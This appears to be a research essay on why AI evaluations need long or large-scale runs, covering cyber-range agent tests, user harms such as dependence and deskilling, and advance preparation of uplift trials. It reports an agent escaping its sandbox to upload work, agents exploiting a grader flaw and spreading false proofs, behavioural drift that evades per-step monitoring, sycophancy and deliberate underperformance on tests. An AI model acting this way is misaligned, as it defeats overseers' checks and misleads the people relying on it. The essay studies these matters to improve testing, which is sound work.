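| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. Twelve runs of median length would take almost eight days one after another, so some must have overlapped. A technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

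Building the range was the slow part and took five months. The institute expected the range to stay difficult for much longer than it did, and now needs a harder one.

A test can end early if the model succeeds, but a failed run takes all the time allowed and shows only that the model didn't succeed within it. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes took 42.6 hours or more, so assessors who stopped every run after a day would have missed most of them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

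The result is strong evidence of skill, but the conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. In a real attack, waiting for an employee to open an email, or staying inactive after setting off an alarm, adds to w in the run-time formula. A realistic test of those parts of an attack would take longer than 15 hours, even with the same model.

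### Problems that appear late or spread

Some behaviour appears only when an agent keeps trying. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, so that it could upload its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. It found a way out and uploaded the work. Earlier models had given up, and a half-hour test of the newer model would probably have shown nothing unusual.

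An agent's behaviour can also drift gradually away from its instructions. Each step may look reasonable given the one before, so a monitor that checks actions one at a time can miss the change. OpenAI therefore argues for monitoring the whole run. Assessors can observe drift only if they let the run continue long enough for it to occur, and nobody has established how long that is.

Stored memory carries behaviour from one run to the next. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, which accepted a proof after the agent redefined a problem's symbols to make an unproven statement trivially true. The agent saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. Assessors who clear an agent's memory after every run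 can't see what it does with such a note.

The trick then spread because the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs. The agents had solved 37 problems honestly before this, according to tbreak, a technology site, and the trick helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected by checking proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop it.

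A bad example may influence agents less than this suggests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the foundation considers it unclear how strongly the cheating spread.

When testing for this kind of spread, running many agents matters more than running them for many days. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a particular cheat during a run. A test of one agent will almost certainly miss it, but with 100 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the agents share a library, the others may be using the cheat within half an hour. Assessors who run the same 100 agents separately would see about one case of cheating and could reasonably dismiss it as rare.

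### Do short runs predict long ones?

Assessors could save a great deal of time if they could predict long runs from short ones. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. If each further hour carries the same 10% risk of failure, the model completes a 40-hour task with probability 0.9^40, or 1.5%. A curve of the type METR uses, with b = 1, also fits the 90% result but gives 18% for the 40-hour task. Assessors can't tell from the one-hour results which prediction is right.

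The available data don't follow a simple curve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Assessors who extrapolate from very short tasks will expect too much of the model on long ones.

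Recent forecasts for tasks with checkable answers have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The time horizon reported in November was already a work week, or about 40 hours.

Time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks seem to overstate what agents can do in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Task length probably explains only part of this gap, since real work is also messier than benchmark tasks, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result.

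Predicting misbehaviour is harder than predicting skill. A hundred clean runs of 10 hours and ten clean runs of 100 hours both total 1,000 hours. If the risk is the same in every hour, the rule of three gives both sets an upper bound of 0.3% per hour, which still allows up to a 26% chance of misbehaviour in a 100-hour run. But if the risk begins only after hour 50, when the agent has filled its memory or grown used to taking shortcuts, the short runs could not have detected it, and only 500 hours of the long runs could have.

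Assessors therefore need at least some runs as long as the agent will work unattended in use. They can start these together, so 30 runs of 30 days take 30 days. If the agent misbehaves in none of them, assessors can put the chance of misbehaviour at no more than about 10% per run. The 30 runs would cost roughly $240,000 at about $11 an hour, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 runs and cost $2.4 million, but the test would still last 30 days.

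A developer that can't wait 30 days can instead limit how long the agent runs. If assessors have tested it for three days, the developer can stop every run after three days and erase the agent's memory, so that users never run it for longer than it was tested. This does little about habits that spread between agents within half an hour, which assessors have to look for by letting many agents work together.

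## Which harms to users appear only after weeks or months of use?

People who use a chatbot for weeks or months may come to depend on it, lose skills they no longer practise, see less of their friends or drift towards the views it expresses. These harms build up with each person's use, so assessors have to follow the same users for a long time to find them. Finding rare harms instead requires many users. A mental health crisis, for example, might affect one user in a thousand, possibly on the first day.

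### A thousand people for one day

A thousand people using a model for one day each produce the same total use as one person using it for a thousand days. As with short and long agent runs, the two are interchangeable only if the daily risk stays the same however long a person uses the model.

Harms that accumulate don't meet that condition. Suppose that daily chatbot use lowers people's emotional health by an average of 0.002 standard deviations (SD) a day, where one SD is a typical difference between a person and the average. After a thousand days at that rate, a previously average person would be worse off than about 98% of the population. To detect the loss after t days by comparing users with non-users, a trial needs about

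n = 15.7/(0.002t)²

people in each group. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting the loss and a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test.

| Days of use | Average loss | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 SD | 3.9 million |
| 7 | 0.014 SD | 80,000 |
| 28 | 0.056 SD | 5,000 |
| 90 | 0.18 SD | 485 |
| 365 | 0.73 SD | 30 |

A trial that lasts ten times as long needs only a hundredth as many people. A trial of a thousand people, half of them non-users, would take about three months. Researchers can reduce all these numbers by measuring people's health at the start and adjusting for it, but the one-day trial would still be infeasible. The formula assumes that the loss begins on the first day. If it begins only after the chatbot has become a habit, a one-day trial of any size would miss it.

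### Dependence and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Participants talked about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

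On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it than lighter users, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. Differences between participants randomly assigned to text and those assigned to voice were small.

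The trial also involved much less use than its length suggests. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole period, which a heavy user could reach in a day. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week, because participants couldn't depend on a chatbot they hadn't used. Their results therefore exclude any change during that week.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence about the effect of time because it reports two trials of different lengths. In one, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered more questions a month later. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five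 versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and assigned them at random.

The table shows how much higher the warm versions scored than the cold ones, in points out of 100. The first row compares the first and twentieth sessions of the longer trial, and the other rows compare the two trials.

| Outcome | One session | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging users found the chatbot | 11 | 4 |
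| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 1.3 (not significant) | 5.8 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | 0.9 (not significant) | 4.9 |
| Emotional and social health | No clear difference | No clear difference |

A one-day test would therefore have overstated the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot and missed its effect on what people wanted later. Sadness at the end of conversations also grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. By the end of the first week, however, users had settled on seeing the chatbot as more of a friend or more of a tool, so a one-week trial could have measured that.

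About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern resembles the early stages of dependence and is a warning sign, but it is far from enough for a diagnosis. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person develops the pattern. Among people who also use the chatbot to discuss emotional topics, they estimate one more person for every 11.

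The clearest effect on health came from the topic of conversation. People who spent the month discussing emotional topics finished with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics, or about 0.002 SD a day. The emotional conversations may not have done harm, though, because compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same.

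In a third trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The Replika users showed no significant change in social health or relationships compared with the word-game players. However, a simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least about 0.4 SD, roughly seven times the one Kirk and colleagues found. The result is evidence against a large average effect over three weeks, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported a greater impact on their relationships, so an average near zero may hide effects on some people.

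### Loss of skill

Much of the direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It included only procedures done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software.

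The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline surprised the researchers, who told The Hospitalist that every participant had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the decline.

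A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their access to AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI, but afterwards their results were not significantly different from their starting level.

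The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. The 95% interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish centres had made it part of routine practice. Relying on AI in some procedures may therefore have affected how carefully the Polish doctors looked in procedures without it. Neither study provides much evidence about how quickly a programmer or a student might lose skills by using a general-purpose model.

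Studies like these take far longer than any review of a new model. The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026.

### Shifted beliefs

Political persuasion is a rare case in which a short test suggests more danger than a long one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

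Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. A likely reason is that people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot, so there were few chances for covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which put people in openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the risk to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the impressive results of persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world.

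Eight weeks may still be too short. If the covert effect kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 0.22 SD after a year, but the trial can't show whether it would keep growing, level off or fade. Researchers have to wait to measure the lasting effect of even a single conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained when participants were asked again a month later.

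### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's tests before launch missed its best-known failure of this kind, which appeared within days. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as "overly flattering or agreeable".

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before releasing an update. The automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares them with the rest, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. It relied on the positive results and released the update.

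The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) adds that it supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI knew the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

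A longer review with the same tests would probably not have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. People tend to like agreeable answers, so an A/B test that measures approval can make a sycophantic model look better. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. The warm chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial became less appealing over time, which points to the same weakness in short-term ratings.

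The expert testers had concerns before launch, so in this case OpenAI needed a way to act on their judgement more than it needed extra weeks of review. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when the metrics look good. The quick withdrawal also means that the episode provides little evidence of how months of flattery affect a person.

### How many users would reveal a doubling?

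Rare harms are easier to study after release, because a popular chatbot has many users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive (cited in Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*).

Suppose OpenAI gives a new model to one random group of users and leaves another on the old model. If a sign occurs at rate p with the old model and 2p with the new one, the sample-size formula for human uplift trials simplifies, for small p, to

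n ≈ 8.56 × 3p/p² ≈ 26/p

people per group. This again gives a 90% chance of detecting the doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Users per group to detect a doubling in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 37,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 17,000 |
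| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 17,000 |

A trial with 981 people, like the one by MIT and OpenAI, would include on average 0.7 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania. If that rate doubled, the average would rise to 1.4, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Running the trial for longer would help less than one might expect, because many of the people who show signs in one week probably also showed them the week before.

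For ChatGPT, 37,000 users is less than 0.005% of the total, so OpenAI could detect a doubling of the rate within a week if the new model has its effect in that week. If the rate doubles only after eight weeks of use, OpenAI would have to wait until the same 37,000 people had used the model for eight weeks, then count for a ninth week to detect the change.

Detection errors increase the number of users the comparison needs. If the true rate is 0.07% and an automated detector finds 80% of the real cases but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, most of the flags are false, and a doubling of the true rate raises the total number of flags by only 36%. OpenAI would then need about 100,000 users per group instead of 37,000, still a tiny share of its users. A smaller company with 50,000 users could not run the comparison in a week.

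These rates count people who show signs of distress, whatever the cause. Many would have been unwell without ChatGPT, so 560,000 is not the number of people it harmed. Unlike a simple comparison of the months before and after a launch, random assignment accounts for this, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who were already unwell.

### What developers can do instead of waiting

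A developer can have results before a new model is ready by running the long study on an earlier model and assuming that the new one affects people in a similar way. That assumption may fail. Kirk and colleagues found that models had become warmer every year. The typical 2025 model had just over half the warmth at which they found the strongest attachment, so its successors could have had a larger effect. The GPT-4o update also shows that a model's behaviour can change sharply while its name stays the same.

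Studies that test several levels of warmth apply to new models better than studies of a single product. Assessors could measure a new model's warmth within hours, then estimate its likely effect on users from the longer trial's curve relating warmth to effect. The only such curve so far comes from British adults using a model far smaller than the frontier models of its day, so it is a rough guide at best.

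A staged release limits the number of people harmed, because the developer starts with a small group and expands only if nothing goes wrong. If a new model doubled the rate of possible psychosis or mania, a first stage of 37,000 users would produce about 26 extra cases in a week, compared with 560,000 if everyone had the model. But to reveal a harm that takes two months to develop, the first stage would have to last at least two months, which would delay the full release as much as a trial would. The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test was already a small first stage, and the sycophantic update looked good in it. After that failure, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some models early. Their comments may help, though volunteers are unlikely to be typical users.

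Monitoring after launch can continue for as long as people use the model. The developer could make it more informative by keeping a random group of users on the old model for several months for comparison. Even then, the developer would see only what people type or say to the model. A doctor's reduced ability to spot polyps or a user's neglected friendship leaves little trace in a chat log. The measurements are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve, and the clinicians it had judge the model's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

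Developers can also test a model's replies before launch, with scripted conversations or simulated users. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. These tests can catch a model that encourages dependence, but they don't measure whether people become dependent.

Monitoring also relies on the developer being able to undo the harm it finds. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o within about a day, but returning to an old model doesn't bring back skills users have lost or reverse changes in their beliefs. Taking a chatbot away can also hurt people who have become attached to it. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot.

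## How much can be prepared before the model exists?

Assessors can write tests, sign contracts and recruit participants before a model exists, but they can't learn how that model behaves until they have it. Under the durations assumed below, preparing a human uplift trial in advance could cut the time needed after the model arrives from about nine months to three.

| Part of the assessment | Possible beforehand | Needs the model |
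|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Questions, grading rules, human baselines | Running the tests and reading the results |
| Elicitation | Tools and prompts that worked on older models | Finding out why this model fails |
| Human uplift trial | Tasks, ethics approval, recruits, analysis plan, comparison group | The AI group's sessions |
| Expert red-teaming | Threat models, contracts, clearances, practice on older safeguards | Attacks, repairs and retests |
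| Agent tests | Simulated computers and networks | The runs |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitoring for the abilities the developer expects | Checking that they work on this model |
| Decision | Thresholds, and what each result would trigger | The judgement |

Some of the work in the last column is repeated for every version. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of a Swiss language model tested each release candidate by hand in five languages, and also tested copies with the refusals removed. Three outside organisations got early access. The test cases could have been ready months earlier, but none of this testing could start without a candidate.

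Safeguards can also be prepared in advance, though they are easy to overlook. The METR essay on the Active Site trial estimates that recent filters for weapons-related requests took teams of engineers months to build. It advises developers to have such filters working before a trial shows that they need them, and to decide in advance which results would make them switch the filters on.

### One uplift trial on two schedules

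The table compares the same trial run by a team that starts from nothing on the day the model arrives and by a team that has prepared everything it can. The eight weeks of sessions match the Active Site trial, and all the other durations are assumptions.

| Step | Weeks | Starting from nothing, ends in week | Everything ready, ends in week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the threat model and tasks | 6 | 6 | Done |
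| Pilot the tasks | 8 | 14 | Done |
| Get ethics and biosafety approval | 6 | 20 | Done |
| Recruit participants | 6 | 26 | Done |
| Train and randomise them | 1 | 27 | Done |
| Set up and check the model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sessions | 8 | 35 | 9 |
| Final scoring and analysis | 2 | 37 | 11 |
| Security review and report | 1 | 38 | 12 |

Design, piloting, approval and recruitment can be done before the model exists, which takes 26 weeks off the critical path. The week of training can also be done in advance, but setting up the model adds a week back. The sessions, analysis and review still take 11 weeks.

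Writing the analysis plan early saves no time, because the team can write it during the sessions. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that assessors often discover flaws in a test only while running it, so a plan registered in advance may commit them to a bad design.

Preparing in advance probably saves more time for a first trial. Park, Sharif and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Evaluation of Cost and Time Required for a Platform Trial*, asked 16 specialists how long medical trials take to set up. For a simple trial with two groups, the average answers were 3.9 months for the protocol and 3.7 months for approvals, or 33 weeks together. If those figures replace the 20 weeks assumed here for design, piloting and approval, starting from nothing takes 51 weeks, while the prepared version still takes 12.

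A team that has prepared nothing can save some time by overlapping steps. According to *Addressing challenges for clinical research responses to emerging epidemics and pandemics*, a French influenza trial could have started a month earlier if its organisers had sought their approvals in parallel. In the schedule above, seeking approval during the pilot would save six weeks, unless the pilot changed the tasks so much that the ethics board had to review them again.

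### Keeping a trial ready

*Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin and colleagues, 2015) describes a British trial of steroids for pandemic influenza that was prepared before a pandemic began. The researchers designed the trial, obtained approvals for 40 sites and then put it into what they called hibernation. They planned to enrol the first patient within four weeks of a pandemic starting, and all 2,200 within about six more weeks.

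*Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a rehearsal for opening a drug trial at one hospital, which had held its approvals for 14 months. The drug reached the packaging unit in three days but didn't reach the hospital until day 28, partly because the person qualified to release it was away and nobody could stand in. A volunteer playing the patient joined on day 30, as arranged. The team also found outdated documents and a stock-control rule that could have ruined the randomisation, because it made pharmacists unpack boxes whose order determined who got which treatment. The rehearsal cost £1,995, which is cheap for finding a fault that serious.

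A trial can therefore still be delayed by a month even when everything is ready. If the uplift trial took four weeks to activate instead of one, its prepared schedule would grow from 12 weeks to 15.

A team planning an uplift study can rehearse it with an older model before the new one exists. Active Site originally required participants to produce at least 5 micrograms of DNA in one task, but cut this to 1 microgram before anyone submitted a sample, to match what its laboratory kits could handle. A full rehearsal would probably have caught the mismatch. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as stand-in participants in pilots, which could expose badly designed tasks cheaply. Agents are less useful for estimating how often beginners contaminate cell cultures.

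Of everything a team can prepare early, recruited participants are the hardest to keep. Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, and such a group may be back in class if the model arrives in October instead of June. Suppose 160 people sign up and 10% of those remaining drop out each month. Only 117 would be left after three months, so a team that needs 160 at that point would have to sign up about 220. Recruiting later avoids these losses, but the study then has to wait for recruitment. Researchers interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) described long recruitment periods that held up their other work too.

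### Trials that never close

In a standing trial, participants are always enrolled, and each new model is tested in an additional group, or arm. The medical equivalent is the platform trial, which *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) describes as open-ended. One master protocol covers all the treatments, which share a comparison group and can enter or leave at different times.

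Researchers began designing one such trial, REMAP-CAP, in 2014 to study severe pneumonia, and registered it in 2016, according to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*. When COVID-19 arrived, they could add treatments for it to a trial that was already running. Britain's RECOVERY trial was new but used the same flexible design. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* reports that it began recruiting nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol. According to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, recruitment began on 19 March 2020, and the organisers announced 89 days later, on 16 June, that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths.

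The shared comparison group saves people. Testing four models in separate trials with 76 people per group takes 608 participants, but with one shared comparison group it takes 380. The best size for that group follows from the statistics. If it has n₀ people and each of k AI groups has n, the variance of each comparison is proportional to

1/n₀ + 1/n

For a fixed total n₀ + kn, this is smallest when n₀ = n√k. With four models, the comparison group should be twice as large as each AI group. STAMPEDE, a British prostate cancer trial that has tested ten treatments since 2005, started with five treatments and a comparison group twice as large as each treatment group. This was close to the ideal ratio of √5, or about 2.2.

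Platform trials take longer to set up than two-group trials, averaging 1.31 years compared with 0.65 in simulations by Park and colleagues. Adding a treatment then takes about three months. Practitioners are less sure that this saves time. McLennan, Griessbach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 practitioners for *Barriers and Facilitators of Platform Trials*. Of the 37 who answered the questions about timing, 33 said that platform trials take longer to plan, 20 said that adding a comparison takes less time than planning a separate trial, and eight said it takes more.

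Three months is too long for AI, because four frontier models came out during Active Site's eight weeks of sessions. Much of the delay in medicine comes from contracts, drug supply and regulators, some of whom treat a new arm as a new trial. An AI trial could avoid most of this if the ethics board approved in advance a rule for adding models. Active Site gave its AI group GPT-5 on the day it was released, but not as a separate arm.

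Constant enrolment also slows the study. Suppose a laboratory has room for 152 people who each stay eight weeks. In a steady state, 19 people leave and 19 start every week. If the team splits the new arrivals evenly between the new model and the comparison group, it needs eight weekly intakes to get 76 people in each, and the last intake finishes 15 weeks after the first one starts. A team with an empty laboratory and 152 recruits waiting would finish in eight weeks.

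The standing trial can make up some of the time by counting people who joined the comparison group in the previous eight weeks. All 19 weekly places can then go to the new model, and the last of its 76 users finishes after 11 weeks. But earlier participants may have had different search tools or less experience with AI. Park and colleagues' simulations avoided this problem by counting only comparison patients who joined in the same period as the treatment group.

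The master protocol, trained staff, laboratory and shared comparison group would carry over from medicine to AI, but the steady supply of participants would not. Hospitals keep admitting new patients, whereas an uplift trial must keep finding and paying new novices, because people who have taken part are no longer novices. Dropping a treatment early would also be harder, because it depends on having some results before most people have enrolled, and an eight-week task gives no final results until the first intake has finished.

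Old results for the AI group are even harder to reuse. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing a past patient's data when the old and new models make the same prediction, since the doctor would then have made a comparable decision. That can work for a model that labels a scan, but two chatbots will almost never have the same eight-week conversation with a novice.

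A standing trial also needs a steady flow of things to test and money to cover the gaps between them. Precision Promise, a platform trial for pancreatic cancer, attracted only two experimental drugs between 2020 and 2024. AI has more models than a trial could test, so someone would have to choose which ones to include. Staff also get no break. One of McLennan and colleagues' respondents said the study nurses were exhausted and glad when their trial stopped. A cheaper arrangement is to repeat a trial with the same team and laboratory. Active Site planned a second novice study for 2026, according to *Active Site*, a page published by the research training programme MATS.

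### When to start

A team that has prepared a trial and put it on hold needs to know when to start it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base the timing of tests on the type of harm. Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires a wide release, so developers can test for it late. They should test earlier for abilities that are dangerous before release, such as acting without permission, deceiving testers, or helping a sophisticated attacker who steals the model during training. They should also test earlier when they expect a bigger jump in ability. If developers can easily reverse a release, they can collect some evidence afterwards, though this doesn't help with sudden, severe harm.

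For early warning, the Forum suggests first identifying the training runs likely to produce a big jump in capability, based on their computing budget and planned changes in method. During those runs, developers can track benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models and an unexpectedly low score are both reasons to investigate at once. A low score may mean that the test is faulty or the model is underperforming on purpose.

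Giving partial credit on a test can make the warning come sooner. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model completes each with probability p, and it must complete all ten to succeed. Its chance of success is p¹⁰, which rises from 0.6% to 11% and then 35% as p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and then 0.9. When p is 0.6, a test that scores only finished tasks shows almost no success, while one that scores each step shows about 60%. Nobody can yet reliably say how gains in step scores translate into real-world ability, so the warning is more useful for deciding when to book a laboratory than for deciding whether a model is safe.

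### Testing an earlier checkpoint

A developer that runs the sessions early, on a checkpoint, has to judge whether the results hold for the final model. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, requires developers that tested only earlier versions to estimate the difference in capability.

As with trials of older models, evidence of danger carries over better than evidence of safety. If a checkpoint already exceeds a capability threshold, later training may hide the ability behind refusals but probably won't remove it, so the developer can start strengthening safeguards at once. If the checkpoint falls short, the result holds only if

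s + d < c

where s is the checkpoint's score, c is the threshold and d is the largest gain that the remaining training might plausibly bring.

Developers can estimate d from earlier models. Suppose the scores of nine earlier models rose by 2 to 12 points between a comparable checkpoint and release. A new model whose checkpoint scores 60 against a threshold of 80 should then end at 72 or less. If the new model is a typical member of the same series, the chance that it gains more than all nine is one in ten. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take 19 comparable earlier models, and few developers will have that many. A new training method would also make the earlier gains a poor guide.

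A model's abilities can change while its total score stays the same. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that overall accuracy can conceal the loss of answers a model used to get right. Overall accuracy can also conceal new abilities. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right both before and after further training may have lost 60 correct answers in history and gained 60 in virology. Assessors therefore have to compare the answers question by question, using identical prompts and software because these can also change the score.

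Checkpoint results about refusals, filters and honesty are the least likely to hold for the final model, since developers often adjust these late. Testing them on a checkpoint is mainly practice for testing the final model. Developers don't always commit to repeating even capability tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 0% for evaluation frequency because the developer set no intervals and said only that it "typically" repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training.

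Running the trial early can still be worthwhile. Suppose a developer finishes the 12-week trial on a checkpoint before the final model is ready, comparing the two versions takes one week, and there is a one-in-four chance that they differ too much and the trial must be repeated. The average delay after the final model is ready is 1 + 0.25 × 12, or four weeks. If the trial must be repeated, the delay is 13 weeks and the developer pays for two trials.

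### How preparations go to waste

Models can become too capable for a test before anyone uses it. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every D months, a test with tasks H times as long as today's models can complete will stay useful for D × log₂H months from the day work on it begins. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a test with tasks eight times as long lasts 10.8 months. If it takes six months to build, that leaves less than five months of use. A short useful life also raises a test's effective cost. The METR essay puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and notes that models beat most such benchmarks within months.

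Teams can also prepare for the wrong threat. Active Site expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without AI. A trial of that step alone would have measured AI's help with a task many novices can already do without it. The Forum notes that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower on existing tests. A laboratory trial with novices also can't show whether a model helps a team of experts design something new, which METR expects to be much harder to study.

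Prepared questions can leak into a model's training data, and the longer they exist, the more chances there are for this to happen. If a fraction f of the questions has leaked and the model has memorised the answers, a true score of s becomes

f + (1 − f)s

If a fifth of the questions have leaked, a model that should score 50% scores 60%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the inflated score is a false alarm, which wastes time but errs on the safe side. Leaks are worse on a test of behaviour, because a model that recognises the scenario may behave well only in that scenario. Assessors can check for leaks by comparing scores on the old questions with scores on new ones of the same difficulty, but they need many new questions. With 200 of each, a ten-point gap is only about two standard errors.

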